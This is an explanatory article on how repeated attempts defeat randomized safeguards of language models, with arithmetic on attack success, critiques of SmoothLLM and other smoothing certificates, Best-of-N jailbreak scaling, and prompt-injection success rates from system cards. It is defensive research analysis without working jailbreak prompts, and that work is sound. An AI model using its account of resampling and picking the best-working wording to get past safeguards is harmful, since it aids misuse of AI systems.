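# How repeated querying weakens randomized defenses of language models

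## What is a randomized defense, and why do repeated attempts matter?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Companies that offer these models to the public try to keep them from helping with some requests, such as requests for working malware. A randomized defense is a safeguard against such requests whose outcome on the same prompt can differ from one query to the next. Some randomized defenses alter a few characters of the prompt, or paraphrase it, before the model reads it. Others ask a language model whether the request is harmful and act on its answer, which can vary between queries. Designers usually state the protection for a single query, either as a proved bound or as a measured percentage, but attackers can query the model many times.

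### How a model samples its answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this as a weighted random choice, controlled by a setting called temperature. If token *i* has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

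exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose an answer can open in only two ways: with a refusal, which has a score of 2, or with compliance, which has a score of 0. At temperature 1, the model opens with compliance about 12% of the time. That falls below 2% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 27% at temperature 2. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even. Lowering it concentrates them on the most likely token, which the software always picks at temperature 0. Each token also affects the ones after it, so one unlikely draw near the beginning can change the rest of the answer.

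A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which in theory removes all chance. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness that designers add on purpose from the randomness of the implementation, which remains when sampling is off. Horace He measured the second kind in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines. He sent one harmless prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. They differed because of server load. The number of requests that a server processes together changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers, and a tiny difference in a sum can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The size of the effect varies a good deal by model. In *The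 Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B gave byte-identical answers across five runs at temperature 0 for 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

### Jailbreaks, and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, has a similar definition based on the intent to get around restrictions on a model's output.

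The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR). Researchers take a list of harmful requests, run the attack on each, and have a judge (a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model) mark the answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the figure is normally the share of *requests* on which the attack succeeded, not the share of individual attacks. The figure therefore doesn't show how many attempts each request got. A "one-shot" ASR allows one attempt per request, while success within N attempts counts a request as broken if at least one of N answers was harmful. The two numbers can differ greatly for the same model.

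An experiment by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, shows how much repeated attempts can matter. They gave Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no attack. With one answer per request, the model complied with none. They then collected 100 answers to each request at temperature 0.8, their software's default. For half of the requests, a language model acting as a strict judge classified at least one answer as harmful.

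The choice of judge matters as much as the number of attempts. On those same 100-answer batches, a check that only looked for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, because every request had at least one answer without such a phrase, though some of these answers were incoherent. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. The judge can also be random. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) give the example of ten answers, seven plainly harmful and three borderline, scored by a sampled judge that calls each borderline answer harmful half the time. One run can report 100% and the next 70% with no change in the model or the attack. They propose counting a jailbreak only when several independent checks all give a harmful result. This seems right for reducing noise from the judge, but applying the same rule to the model's answers measures how reliably a prompt works,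 which matters little to an attacker who needs it to work once.

### Where chance enters

Chance can enter a defended system in four places:

- **The attacker's wording.** The attacker can vary the prompt at random, so that every attempt is slightly different. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, built their attack on this: it resamples small variations of a request until one of them gets a harmful answer.
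- **Noise from the defender.** Smoothing defenses run the model on n noisy copies of the input and return the majority or average result.
- **The verdict.** If a language model decides whether to block a request, and decides at a temperature above 0, its decision is a draw like any other.
- **The answer.** Even with no added safeguard, a model's refusal is itself a piece of sampled text.

The verdict is the easiest of these to overlook. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare two published defenses that ask a language model whether a request is harmful. In SAGE, the protected model assesses the request and answers it in the same generated text, so each attempt samples a new safety decision as well as a new answer. In SelfDefend, a separate model gives the verdict at temperature 0, so resubmitting the same prompt should produce the same verdict each time, apart from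 server noise.

A jailbreak's success therefore often depends on chance. When Hughes and colleagues took text prompts that had worked once and sent them again at temperature 1, the prompts produced harmful answers only about 30% of the time.

### The attacker who may try again

In most of this work, the attacker has black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read answers but can't see the model's weights or internal calculations. They can make N attempts, need only one to succeed, and lose almost nothing when one fails. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. Their attacker targets an image classifier and submits the same input each time.

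The assumption that an attacker loses almost nothing by failing is realistic for many public services. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of running their attack with 100 attempts on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, at $9. The assumption is no longer realistic if the provider suspends accounts after a run of refusals.

The attacker must also be able to recognize a success. With an image classifier this is easy, because the returned label shows whether the attack worked. With a chatbot, anyone can tell a refusal from an answer, but a novice who asks for a technical procedure may be unable to tell a correct one from one that is fluent but made up. An attacker who can't identify the useful answers gains less than the success rate suggests. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an attack got past SAGE at least once on 67 of 100 harmful requests, but only 24 of the 100 yielded an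 answer with operationally useful specifics.

### The arithmetic of independent attempts

Let p be the per-attempt success probability, the chance that a single attempt gets a harmful answer past the defense. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. At least one succeeds in every other case, so

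P(success within N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a defense stops 99% of attempts, then p = 1%. The chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance reaches 99% when 0.99^N = 0.01, which gives N = ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) ≈ 458.2, so the attacker needs 459 attempts.

The numbers below assume per-attempt probabilities of 1%, 3% and 5%, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses for its illustrative curves, and 0.1% for a stronger defense.

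| p | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 100 attempts | Attempts needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 4,603 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 459 |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | 152 |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 90 |

When the chance p that an attempt succeeds is small, an attacker needs roughly 4.6 / p attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success. If a defender makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many. This helps, but not much if queries cost a few cents each.

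The same arithmetic applies to mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, then an attack that produces 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of being counted as a success. Nguyen and colleagues warn that selecting among many responses can amplify false positives in this way. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand.

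The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts may not be. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Near-duplicate attempts may succeed less often, and if every attempt has the same outcome, the chance of success stays at p however large N gets. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in their own code, where one arm of the experiment sent a fixed prompt to a model at temperature 0, so its hundred attempts were effectively one attempt repeated. They reran the experiments at temperature 1 and now recommend checking how many of the N answers are distinct.

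### Why an average says little about a persistent attacker

Safety tests tend to report the average share of attempts that a defense stops. But only the most successful attempt matters to an attacker who wants one harmful answer and can discard the refusals.

It is tempting to put the average into the formula as p and read off the risk, but p differs from one request to another. Imagine two models, each tested on 100 harmful requests, each with an average per-attempt success of 1%. The first model has p = 1% on every request, and an attacker with 100 independent attempts per request should expect to break about 63 of them. The second always complies with one request and never with the other 99. A hundred attempts break that one request, and so would a million. (With independent attempts on each request, an even spread is the worst case for the defender, because 1 − (1 − p)^N rises steeply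 near zero and then levels off.)

Real models show the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts under 49 sampling settings, using two Llama 2 models. The one-shot success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed on a given try, but they also raised the chance of success for many others from practically zero to slightly above it, which can be enough to produce a success within 49 tries.

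Two defenses can rank differently by the average share of attempts they stop than by the number of requests an attacker eventually breaks. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE and a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, as protection for the model Gemma 2 9B, with 100 attempts on each of 100 requests. SAGE stopped 99.8% of the attempts and the classifier 95.6%, which makes SAGE look about twenty times better. But the attacker broke 12 requests under SAGE and 10 under the classifier. The percentages imply that about 20 of the 10,000 attempts succeeded against SAGE, spread over 12 requests, and about 440 against the classifier, concentrated on 10. SAGE's twentyfold advantage disappears when we count broken requests, although the gap between 12 and 10 is too small to show that the classifier is better.

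Passing a single test doesn't show that a model will handle a prompt safely every time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that prompts that passed as safe in shallow testing often turned out to fail occasionally when the researchers ran them many more times.

### One harmful answer, or one hidden fact

In the attacks described so far, the attacker wants one harmful answer. An attacker can also query a model repeatedly and combine the answers to infer something hidden. Vassilev and colleagues similarly separate attacks that enable misuse from attacks that invade privacy, such as those that extract an operator's confidential instructions to the model or private documents the model has been given.

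Repeated attempts help with the two aims in different ways. Suppose a service answers questions about a confidential number and adds fresh random noise, with standard deviation σ, to each reply. One reply reveals little, but the average of N independent replies is off by only about σ/√N, so 100 replies shrink the noise tenfold and 10,000 shrink it a hundredfold. Every reply improves the estimate, even if no single reply is a failure of the defense. Computer scientists devised differential privacy for leaks of this kind. It bounds how much a random output can depend on any small part of the input. An attacker seeking a harmful answer, by contrast, keeps only the best reply, and no number of attempts will help if p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is exactly zero.

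A defense can hold against one aim and fail against the other. A model might never produce a harmful sentence, yet an attacker could work out a confidential figure by combining its noisy replies. Another model might reveal no confidential data but still write malware on the four-hundredth request. An attacker can also combine the two aims, because the rate at which a defense blocks a particular wording is itself a hidden quantity. If a wording gets through 30% of the time, an attacker can estimate that rate from 100 attempts with a standard error of under five percentage points. After measuring several wordings this way, the attacker can use the remaining attempts on the best of them.

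## What does a smoothing defense guarantee for one query?

Unlike most safeguards, smoothing defenses let their designers write a formula for the per-attempt success probability p. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) designed the best-known example, SmoothLLM, for attacks that append a string of characters to a harmful request. One such attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a model's internal gradients to search for a string that makes the model comply. The string usually looks like gibberish, and randomly changing a tenth of its characters could bring the attack's success rate below 1%.

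### How SmoothLLM works

SmoothLLM handles each query in four steps:

1. It makes n copies of the prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, choosing the positions and the new characters at random. It alters the whole prompt, because the defender doesn't know where an attack string might be, or whether there is one.
2. The model answers every copy separately.
3. A judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The vote comes out as harmful only if more than half of the answers are harmful, so a tie counts as harmless.
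4. The system picks one of the answers that agree with the vote, at random, and sends it to the user.

Because of the last step, SmoothLLM doesn't block anything. It returns a harmful answer when most of the answers are harmful, and a harmless one when most are harmless. This is a slightly odd design, since a defender whose judge has flagged six answers out of ten could refuse instead. The mathematics below is also based on a judge that never makes mistakes, and a defender with such a judge wouldn't need a vote.

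In tests, SmoothLLM worked very well against GCG, the attack it was built for. Without the defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna, an open model, and on about half against Llama 2. With more than six copies and randomly swapped characters, both rates fell below 1%. SmoothLLM did less well against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in fluent prose. With ten copies and 5% of characters changed, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 82% to 47%. The noise also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies and 5% noise lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%.

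### The certificate

Robey and colleagues define the defense success probability (DSP) as the chance that the answer returned for a given prompt is harmless, so p = 1 − DSP. Let α be the chance that one noisy copy gets a harmless answer. The copies are independent, so the number of harmless answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

DSP = Σ C(n, t) α^t (1 − α)^(n−t), summed over t from ⌈n/2⌉ to n

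Here C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of n, and each term is the chance that exactly t answers are harmless. The sum starts at half of n, rounded up, because a tie also counts as a successful defense.

To find α, the certificate needs an assumption about the attack. An attack string is *k-unstable* if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of its characters have changed, and works whenever fewer have. Under that assumption α is simply the chance that the noise changes at least k characters inside the string. Suppose a prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the attack string, and the defense picks M positions to change. The chance that exactly i of them land in the string is

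C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Adding it up for i ≥ k gives α, apart from a small correction for replacement characters that happen to match the originals. (The formula in *SmoothLLM* has C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) should be, so its probabilities don't add up to 1. Later work prints the correct version.)

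The value of α depends heavily on k. The average GCG prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the attack string. With 10% noise, the defense changes 16 characters, and α is about 0.99 if k = 5 and about 0.79 if k = 8. With 5% noise, it changes only eight characters, so an attack with k = 8 fails only if all eight are in the attack string, and α drops below 0.01. The defender chooses the amount of noise but can't see k, which is a property of the attacker's string.

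### Ten copies, each harmless 80% of the time

Take n = 10 and α = 0.8. The defense fails if six or more of the ten answers are harmful, and the chance of that is

Σ C(10, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(10−j), summed over j from 6 to 10 ≈ 0.64%

For a single query, the defense is strong, with a DSP of 99.4%. A single noisy copy would fail 20% of the time, so the vote makes failure about thirty times rarer.

The attacker can also submit the same prompt repeatedly. SmoothLLM draws fresh noise for every query, so the attempts are independent and p stays at 0.64%. The attacker's chance of at least one success is 47% within 100 attempts and 99.8% within 1,000. The first success takes 157 attempts on average. The attacker doesn't have to improve the prompt or learn anything from the failures.

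The published probability of 99.4% is still correct for one query if the assumption holds. It is calculated over the n noisy copies made for that query and doesn't cover a second query with fresh noise, so it isn't the share of attackers that the defense stops.

Robey and colleagues conclude that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker, because GCG makes about 256,000 queries to a model to produce one attack string, while SmoothLLM typically uses 20 copies or fewer. But the attacker makes those 256,000 queries only once, while the defender runs the copies for every query. In the example above, the defender runs the model ten times to answer each resubmission of the string. The attacker would need 157 more queries on average, which adds almost nothing to the 256,000 already made, and the defender would have to run the model 1,570 times.

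### Attack strings that sometimes survive

Real attack strings don't stop working at a sharp threshold. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, generated GCG and PAIR attacks for 500 harmful requests on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They then measured how often the attacks still worked after i random character changes. The success rate fell steeply at first and then leveled off above zero, and a curve of the form a·e^(−bi) + c fitted well. For GCG on Llama 2 with swapped characters, the fitted curve was

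success rate ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376 i) + 0.013

They explain the shape by supposing that a few characters in the string are critical. If each random change has the same chance of hitting a critical character, the chance that none does shrinks exponentially with the number of changes. The constant c is the attack success rate that remains however many characters change. It was higher for PAIR, whose prompts work through their meaning, which a few typos don't change.

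An attack whose success rate has a floor above zero can't be k-unstable for any k, because some copies still succeed after k or more changes. The original assumption, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra call overly conservative, errs in both directions. It treats every copy with fewer than k changes as harmful, although the fitted curve for Llama 2 falls to about 21% after one change. It also treats every copy with k or more changes as harmless, which makes the certificate too optimistic. For GCG, part of the floor may be measurement error. Robey and colleagues found that under heavy noise, models often replied that the question made no sense, and that judges which look for refusal phrases counted these replies as jailbreaks.

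The replacement assumption allows for survivors. An attack string is *(k, ε)-unstable* if, given that at least k of its characters have changed, the jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε. (This ε is unrelated to the epsilon of differential privacy.) The binomial formula stays the same, and α now has a lower bound:

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k changes land in the string)

Setting ε = 0 recovers the original guarantee, apart from the small correction for matching characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also give a tighter bound, which uses the fitted curve to include the chance that the attack fails on copies with fewer than k changes.

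In the paper's worked example, an organization wants a DSP of at least 95% against GCG on Llama 2. The organization accepts ε = 5%, and the fitted curve first falls below 5% at six changes, so k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defense changes 24. The chance that at least six of those changes land in the attack string is 97.8%, so α is at least 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies, and the vote then fails at most about twice in 100,000 queries. The table compares this case with the earlier example.

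| Attempts (N) | Success within N, α = 0.8 | Success within N, α = 0.93 (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 47% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 2% |
| 10,000 | about 100% | 19% |

A modest increase in α helps the defender a great deal, because six copies out of ten have to fail together. But the organization's target was only 95% per query. A defense that just met it would have p = 5%, and 100 attempts would almost certainly break it. Even two copies would be enough to meet the target here. Both would fail at most 0.5% of the time, but an attacker would still have up to a 40% chance of success within 100 attempts. Anyone using this method to choose settings should start from the number of attempts they expect and work back to a per-query target. The method doesn't do this. Its threat model covers a single run of SmoothLLM, in which the attacker can't see the random changes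 or adapt to them.

A second problem is that the definition concerns one attack string, while the fitted curve averages over many and can hide a few that always get past the defense. For such a string, α is zero, the attacker wins every vote, and the calculation above doesn't apply. Kumarappan and Mehrotra do warn that the parameters depend on the model and the attack, and that a defender would have to refit them for each combination.

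### Disrupt-and-Rectify smoothing

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) certify a smoothing defense in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. They observe that text full of random typos is unlike anything a model saw in training, so the model's behavior on such text is hard to predict. Their defense therefore changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of seven rewriting operations, such as correcting the spelling, summarizing or paraphrasing. These operations come from an earlier defense by Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. The model answers the repaired copies, and a majority vote decides whether to accept the request. If the vote is to accept, the model answers the original question without noise. Otherwise the user gets one of the refusals.

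Disrupt-and-Rectify's main advantage over SmoothLLM is that it preserves more of the model's usefulness. On a test of following instructions, Vicuna scored 38.1% undefended, 36.7% under the best version of Disrupt-and-Rectify, and 19.8% under SmoothLLM. Attackers who ran PAIR directly against the defended system also succeeded less often. They succeeded on 22% of requests to Vicuna and 16% to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, compared with 60% and 40% under SmoothLLM. These rates are still high, although the paper's title uses the word "guaranteed".

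The guarantee itself applies to any smoothing defense that takes a majority vote. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value. Write β for the failure probability that the defender will tolerate. The vote refuses a harmful request with probability at least 1 − β if

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/β) / (2n) )

This bound is loose for small n, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. With n = 10 and α = 0.8, it guarantees only an 83.5% chance of refusal, while the exact binomial formula gives 99.4%. Even if every copy were certain to be refused, the bound would guarantee only 99.3%. The exact formula needs the same inputs and is easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the bound for a vote this small.

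The theorem also does not specify how large α is. Lin and colleagues link it to the noise by assuming that α rises at least in proportion to the percentage of the prompt that the defense changes. They call the slope a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast a function can change, but the argument needs a lower limit. That lower limit, much like k, would have to be measured for each attack. Their theorem covers one vote on one prompt, and they state no guarantee over several queries.

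### Certified Semantic Smoothing

The certificates so far assume that noise breaks the attack. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger guarantee, which would cover every possible change to a prompt up to a certain number of tokens, called the certified radius. Certificates of this type are common for image classifiers, where the defender adds Gaussian noise to the pixels.

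Certified Semantic Smoothing hides tokens instead of corrupting them. It leaves the operator's instructions and the chat formatting unchanged, keeps a random subset of the user's tokens, and prevents the model from attending to the rest. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote between refusing and complying. Models perform poorly on text full of gaps, so Cheng and colleagues first train the model to recognize harmful requests from fragments.

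Suppose the user's text has L tokens, the defense keeps s of them, and the attacker has edited r. If the defense happens to hide all r edited tokens, the model sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The chance of this is again hypergeometric:

ρ = C(L − r, s) / C(L, s)

The attack can therefore affect the outcome only in the remaining 1 − ρ of cases. At worst, it lowers the probability of refusal by 1 − ρ and raises the probability of compliance by the same amount, so refusal is guaranteed to remain the majority outcome if it originally led compliance by more than 2(1 − ρ).

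This argument is sound, but the paper's theorem requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is 1 less than the 2(1 − ρ) derived in its proof. At the recommended setting, the defense keeps 70% of tokens, so it hides a single edited token 30% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, the proof requires a lead of 1.4, but a lead between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The proof therefore doesn't certify even one edit at this setting, and the reported average radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG doesn't follow from it.

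The weaker printed condition doesn't support that figure either. Cheng and colleagues estimate the lead from 100,000 random samples at 99.9% confidence. Even if all the samples agree, the largest lead the researchers can establish is about 0.9999, which would certify at most seven edits under the printed condition. Under the correct condition, the defense would have to keep only 10% of tokens to certify up to six edits. At that setting, the model scored 34% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 68% at the recommended setting.

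The error doesn't affect the measured results, which are good. GCG's success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. But these are one-shot measurements, and no proof supports them.

A correct certificate of this type would cover all prompts within the radius at once, so trying many of them wouldn't help a persistent attacker. Sampling error would remain, however, because the certificate describes the majority over all possible ways of hiding tokens, while a working system estimates that majority from a sample. The reported response time of about two seconds suggests that the system uses far fewer than 100,000 samples to answer a user, so its verdict on a borderline prompt could vary between queries. Cheng and colleagues state no guarantee over several queries, and their 99.9% confidence applies to one certification at a time.

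### Do real jailbreaks satisfy the assumptions?

SmoothLLM's certificate applies only if the attack sits in a limited part of the prompt and changing a limited number of characters breaks it. GCG strings come close to meeting these conditions. Many jailbreaks shared online don't, because they are ordinary prose, such as an elaborate role-play scenario, and the whole text carries the attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) examines what happens to smoothing defenses in that case.

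Before looking at the data, they wrote down each defense's assumption and predicted what would happen if it failed. For SmoothLLM, they reasoned that changing a few characters doesn't alter what a story means, so breaking the attack would take more changes than the defense makes. α would then fall toward zero for any prompt that works on the undefended model, and the vote would return roughly what that model would have said anyway. They then ran 100 single-turn jailbreak prompts from public sources against six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt with 10% of characters swapped, and a safety classifier judged the answers.

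The prediction held on average. The undefended models gave harmful answers to 13.33% of prompts (80 of 600), compared with 15.17% (91 of 600) under SmoothLLM, a difference that chance could easily produce. The defense based on paraphrasing and similar rewrites did no better, at 16.00%. Four of the six models had refused every prompt without any defense, so nearly all of the evidence comes from the other two. The rate of harmful answers fell from 56% to 49% on IBM's Granite 4.1, which is within the range of chance, and rose from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4.

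The increase on Phi-4 is the audit's most striking result, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The reported p-value is about 0.03, and a standard correction for testing six models, which was not applied, would require a value below about 0.008. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disturbs the surface features of a prompt that trigger a refusal but leaves its meaning intact. They predict that more noise would make a borderline model like Phi-4 even less safe, which would be easy to check.

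The vote could also produce an increase, even if the noise had no effect. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 70% of the time. Then six or more answers out of ten will be harmful about 85% of the time. For a prompt that works 30% of the time, the figure is about 5%. Voting therefore raises the success rate of prompts that already work often and lowers it for those that rarely work, so the average can move either way. The audit recorded one undefended answer per prompt, so its data can't separate this explanation from the other.

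Smoothing helped in one case. Self-Denoised Smoothing, which hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill in the gaps before voting, cut the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28%, a much larger drop than chance would explain. On Phi-4, the rate again rose, to 36%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The certificates for this method cover a different task, classifying short texts, so they predicted neither result.

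The audit used a weak attacker who took prompts from public collections, knew nothing about the defense and submitted each prompt to the defended model once. Resubmitting the failed prompts could therefore only raise the 38% and 49% figures.

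## How fast does attack success grow with the number of attempts?

If every request had the same chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in N attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^N. On real models, the success rate rises quickly at first and then much more slowly than this formula predicts. Researchers disagree about the exact shape of the curve, which matters to anyone who wants to use a test of 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 10,000.

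### Ten thousand attempts on 159 requests

Most of this work starts from Best-of-N, an attack that Hughes and colleagues posted in December 2024 and presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They tested it on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, using up to 10,000 random variations of each.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, complied with one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when asked once in plain wording. The attack got it to comply with 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000, so more than half of the requests that succeeded did so within the first 100 attempts. Within 10,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on at least 50% of requests for all eight models tested, and on 89% for GPT-4o.

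Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula fits these curves well:

−ln(ASR) = a N^(−b)

Here ASR means success within N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Claude's figures at 100 and 10,000 attempts give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. With that b, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves −ln(ASR). On this curve, ASR is about 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach about 88% at 100,000.

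The formula was fitted to the first 1,000 attempts and then used to forecast the attack success rate at the final count, which was 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The forecasts missed by 4.6 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for the models the attack broke most often.

The way the curves were drawn may explain part of this. The attack stops at the first success, so each broken request supplies only one success, and the early part of the curve was estimated by reshuffling the recorded attempts. If a run succeeds on its second attempt, reshuffling has a 50% chance of moving that success to the first. For a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the procedure as described would estimate first-attempt success at 4.7% on average. Such an error raises the left end of the curve and makes it look flatter than it is, which leads to forecasts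 that are too low.

An attacker can also succeed in fewer attempts by combining Best-of-N with another jailbreak. On Claude, Best-of-N alone took about 6,000 attempts to succeed on 74% of requests. Adding a fixed opening text reduced that to 274, even though the text on its own succeeded on only 6.3% of requests.

### Figures for newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. System cards, the documents companies publish with new models, now sometimes report attack success by number of attempts, though mostly for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else.

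VentureBeat reported attack success rates from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed on all 200 attempts.

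If every scenario had p = 17.8%, an attacker's success rate would pass 78.6% after eight attempts. It took 200 because the scenarios differed widely. Attacks succeeded almost at once in some and failed on every attempt in about a fifth. Fitting Hughes and colleagues' curve to the two unprotected figures gives interpolated estimates of about 48% at 10 attempts and 73% at 100. The coding result is encouraging, but 200 failures in a row on a single scenario are still compatible with a p of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

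Later models seem to do better. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 reports the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. These comparisons don't show how quickly attack success grows with repeated attempts, so they can't replace the figures for 1 and 200 attempts.

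### Varying the prompt and repeating it

An attacker can resend the same prompt or try variations of it. Hughes and colleagues compared the two approaches by sending each plain request 500 times at temperature 1. Varying the prompt succeeded on 24% of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times as many as repeating it, respectively. Repetition alone therefore succeeded on about 7%, 2.5% and 19% of requests. (The paper assigns 56% to GPT-4o and 68% to Claude, but its other results fit the reverse.)

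Varying the request also makes up for most of the randomness that a defender removes by lowering the temperature. At temperature 0, repeating a plain request 500 times barely raised the attacker's success rate. Best-of-N still worked, though its success rate on text requests fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

Text prompts that had worked once produced harmful answers only about 30% of the time when sent again. The rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across text, images and speech, the average was about 20%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness in the system instead of finding reliable prompts.

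Some variations of a request must be much more likely to work than others, even if few of them work every time. On Claude, variations that have succeeded once succeed again 46% of the time. Fresh variations of most requests succeed far less often, or the attack wouldn't need hundreds of attempts. If all variations of a request were equally likely to work, one that had already succeeded would do no better than a fresh one.

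### Why unequal requests bend the curve

Requests differ in difficulty even more clearly than variations do, and a request that is hard to get past one model tends to be hard to get past another. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each took to succeed, the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

How fast attack success grows with the number of attempts depends on how p is spread across requests, so an attacker can break very different numbers of requests on two models with the same average p. The SABER method, from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), describes this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

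Under a Beta distribution with parameters u and v, the relative frequency of each value of p is proportional to

p^(u−1) × (1 − p)^(v−1)

The average p is u / (u + v). If u is below 1, the frequency rises steeply toward p = 0, so many requests are very hard to break. (Feng and colleagues write α and β for u and v.)

To find the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, we average the failure probability (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the expression above by (1 − p)^N simply adds N to the exponent of (1 − p), which gives another Beta curve whose area is known. The result is

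unbroken share = [Γ(u + v) / Γ(v)] × [Γ(v + N) / Γ(u + v + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−u), so

success within N attempts ≈ 1 − C N^(−u), with C = Γ(u + v) / Γ(v)

After N attempts, the attacker has broken nearly all requests whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/N, and the unbroken requests mostly have p below 1/N. The share of requests with p that low shrinks as N^(−u), so the unbroken share falls as a power law. With u = 0.5, halving the number of unbroken requests takes four times as many attempts.

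The table compares three defenses that all let through 1% of attempts on average. The Beta distribution in the middle column has u = 0.5 and v = 50.

| Attempts (N) | p = 1% on every request | Beta distribution | 1 request in 100 always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
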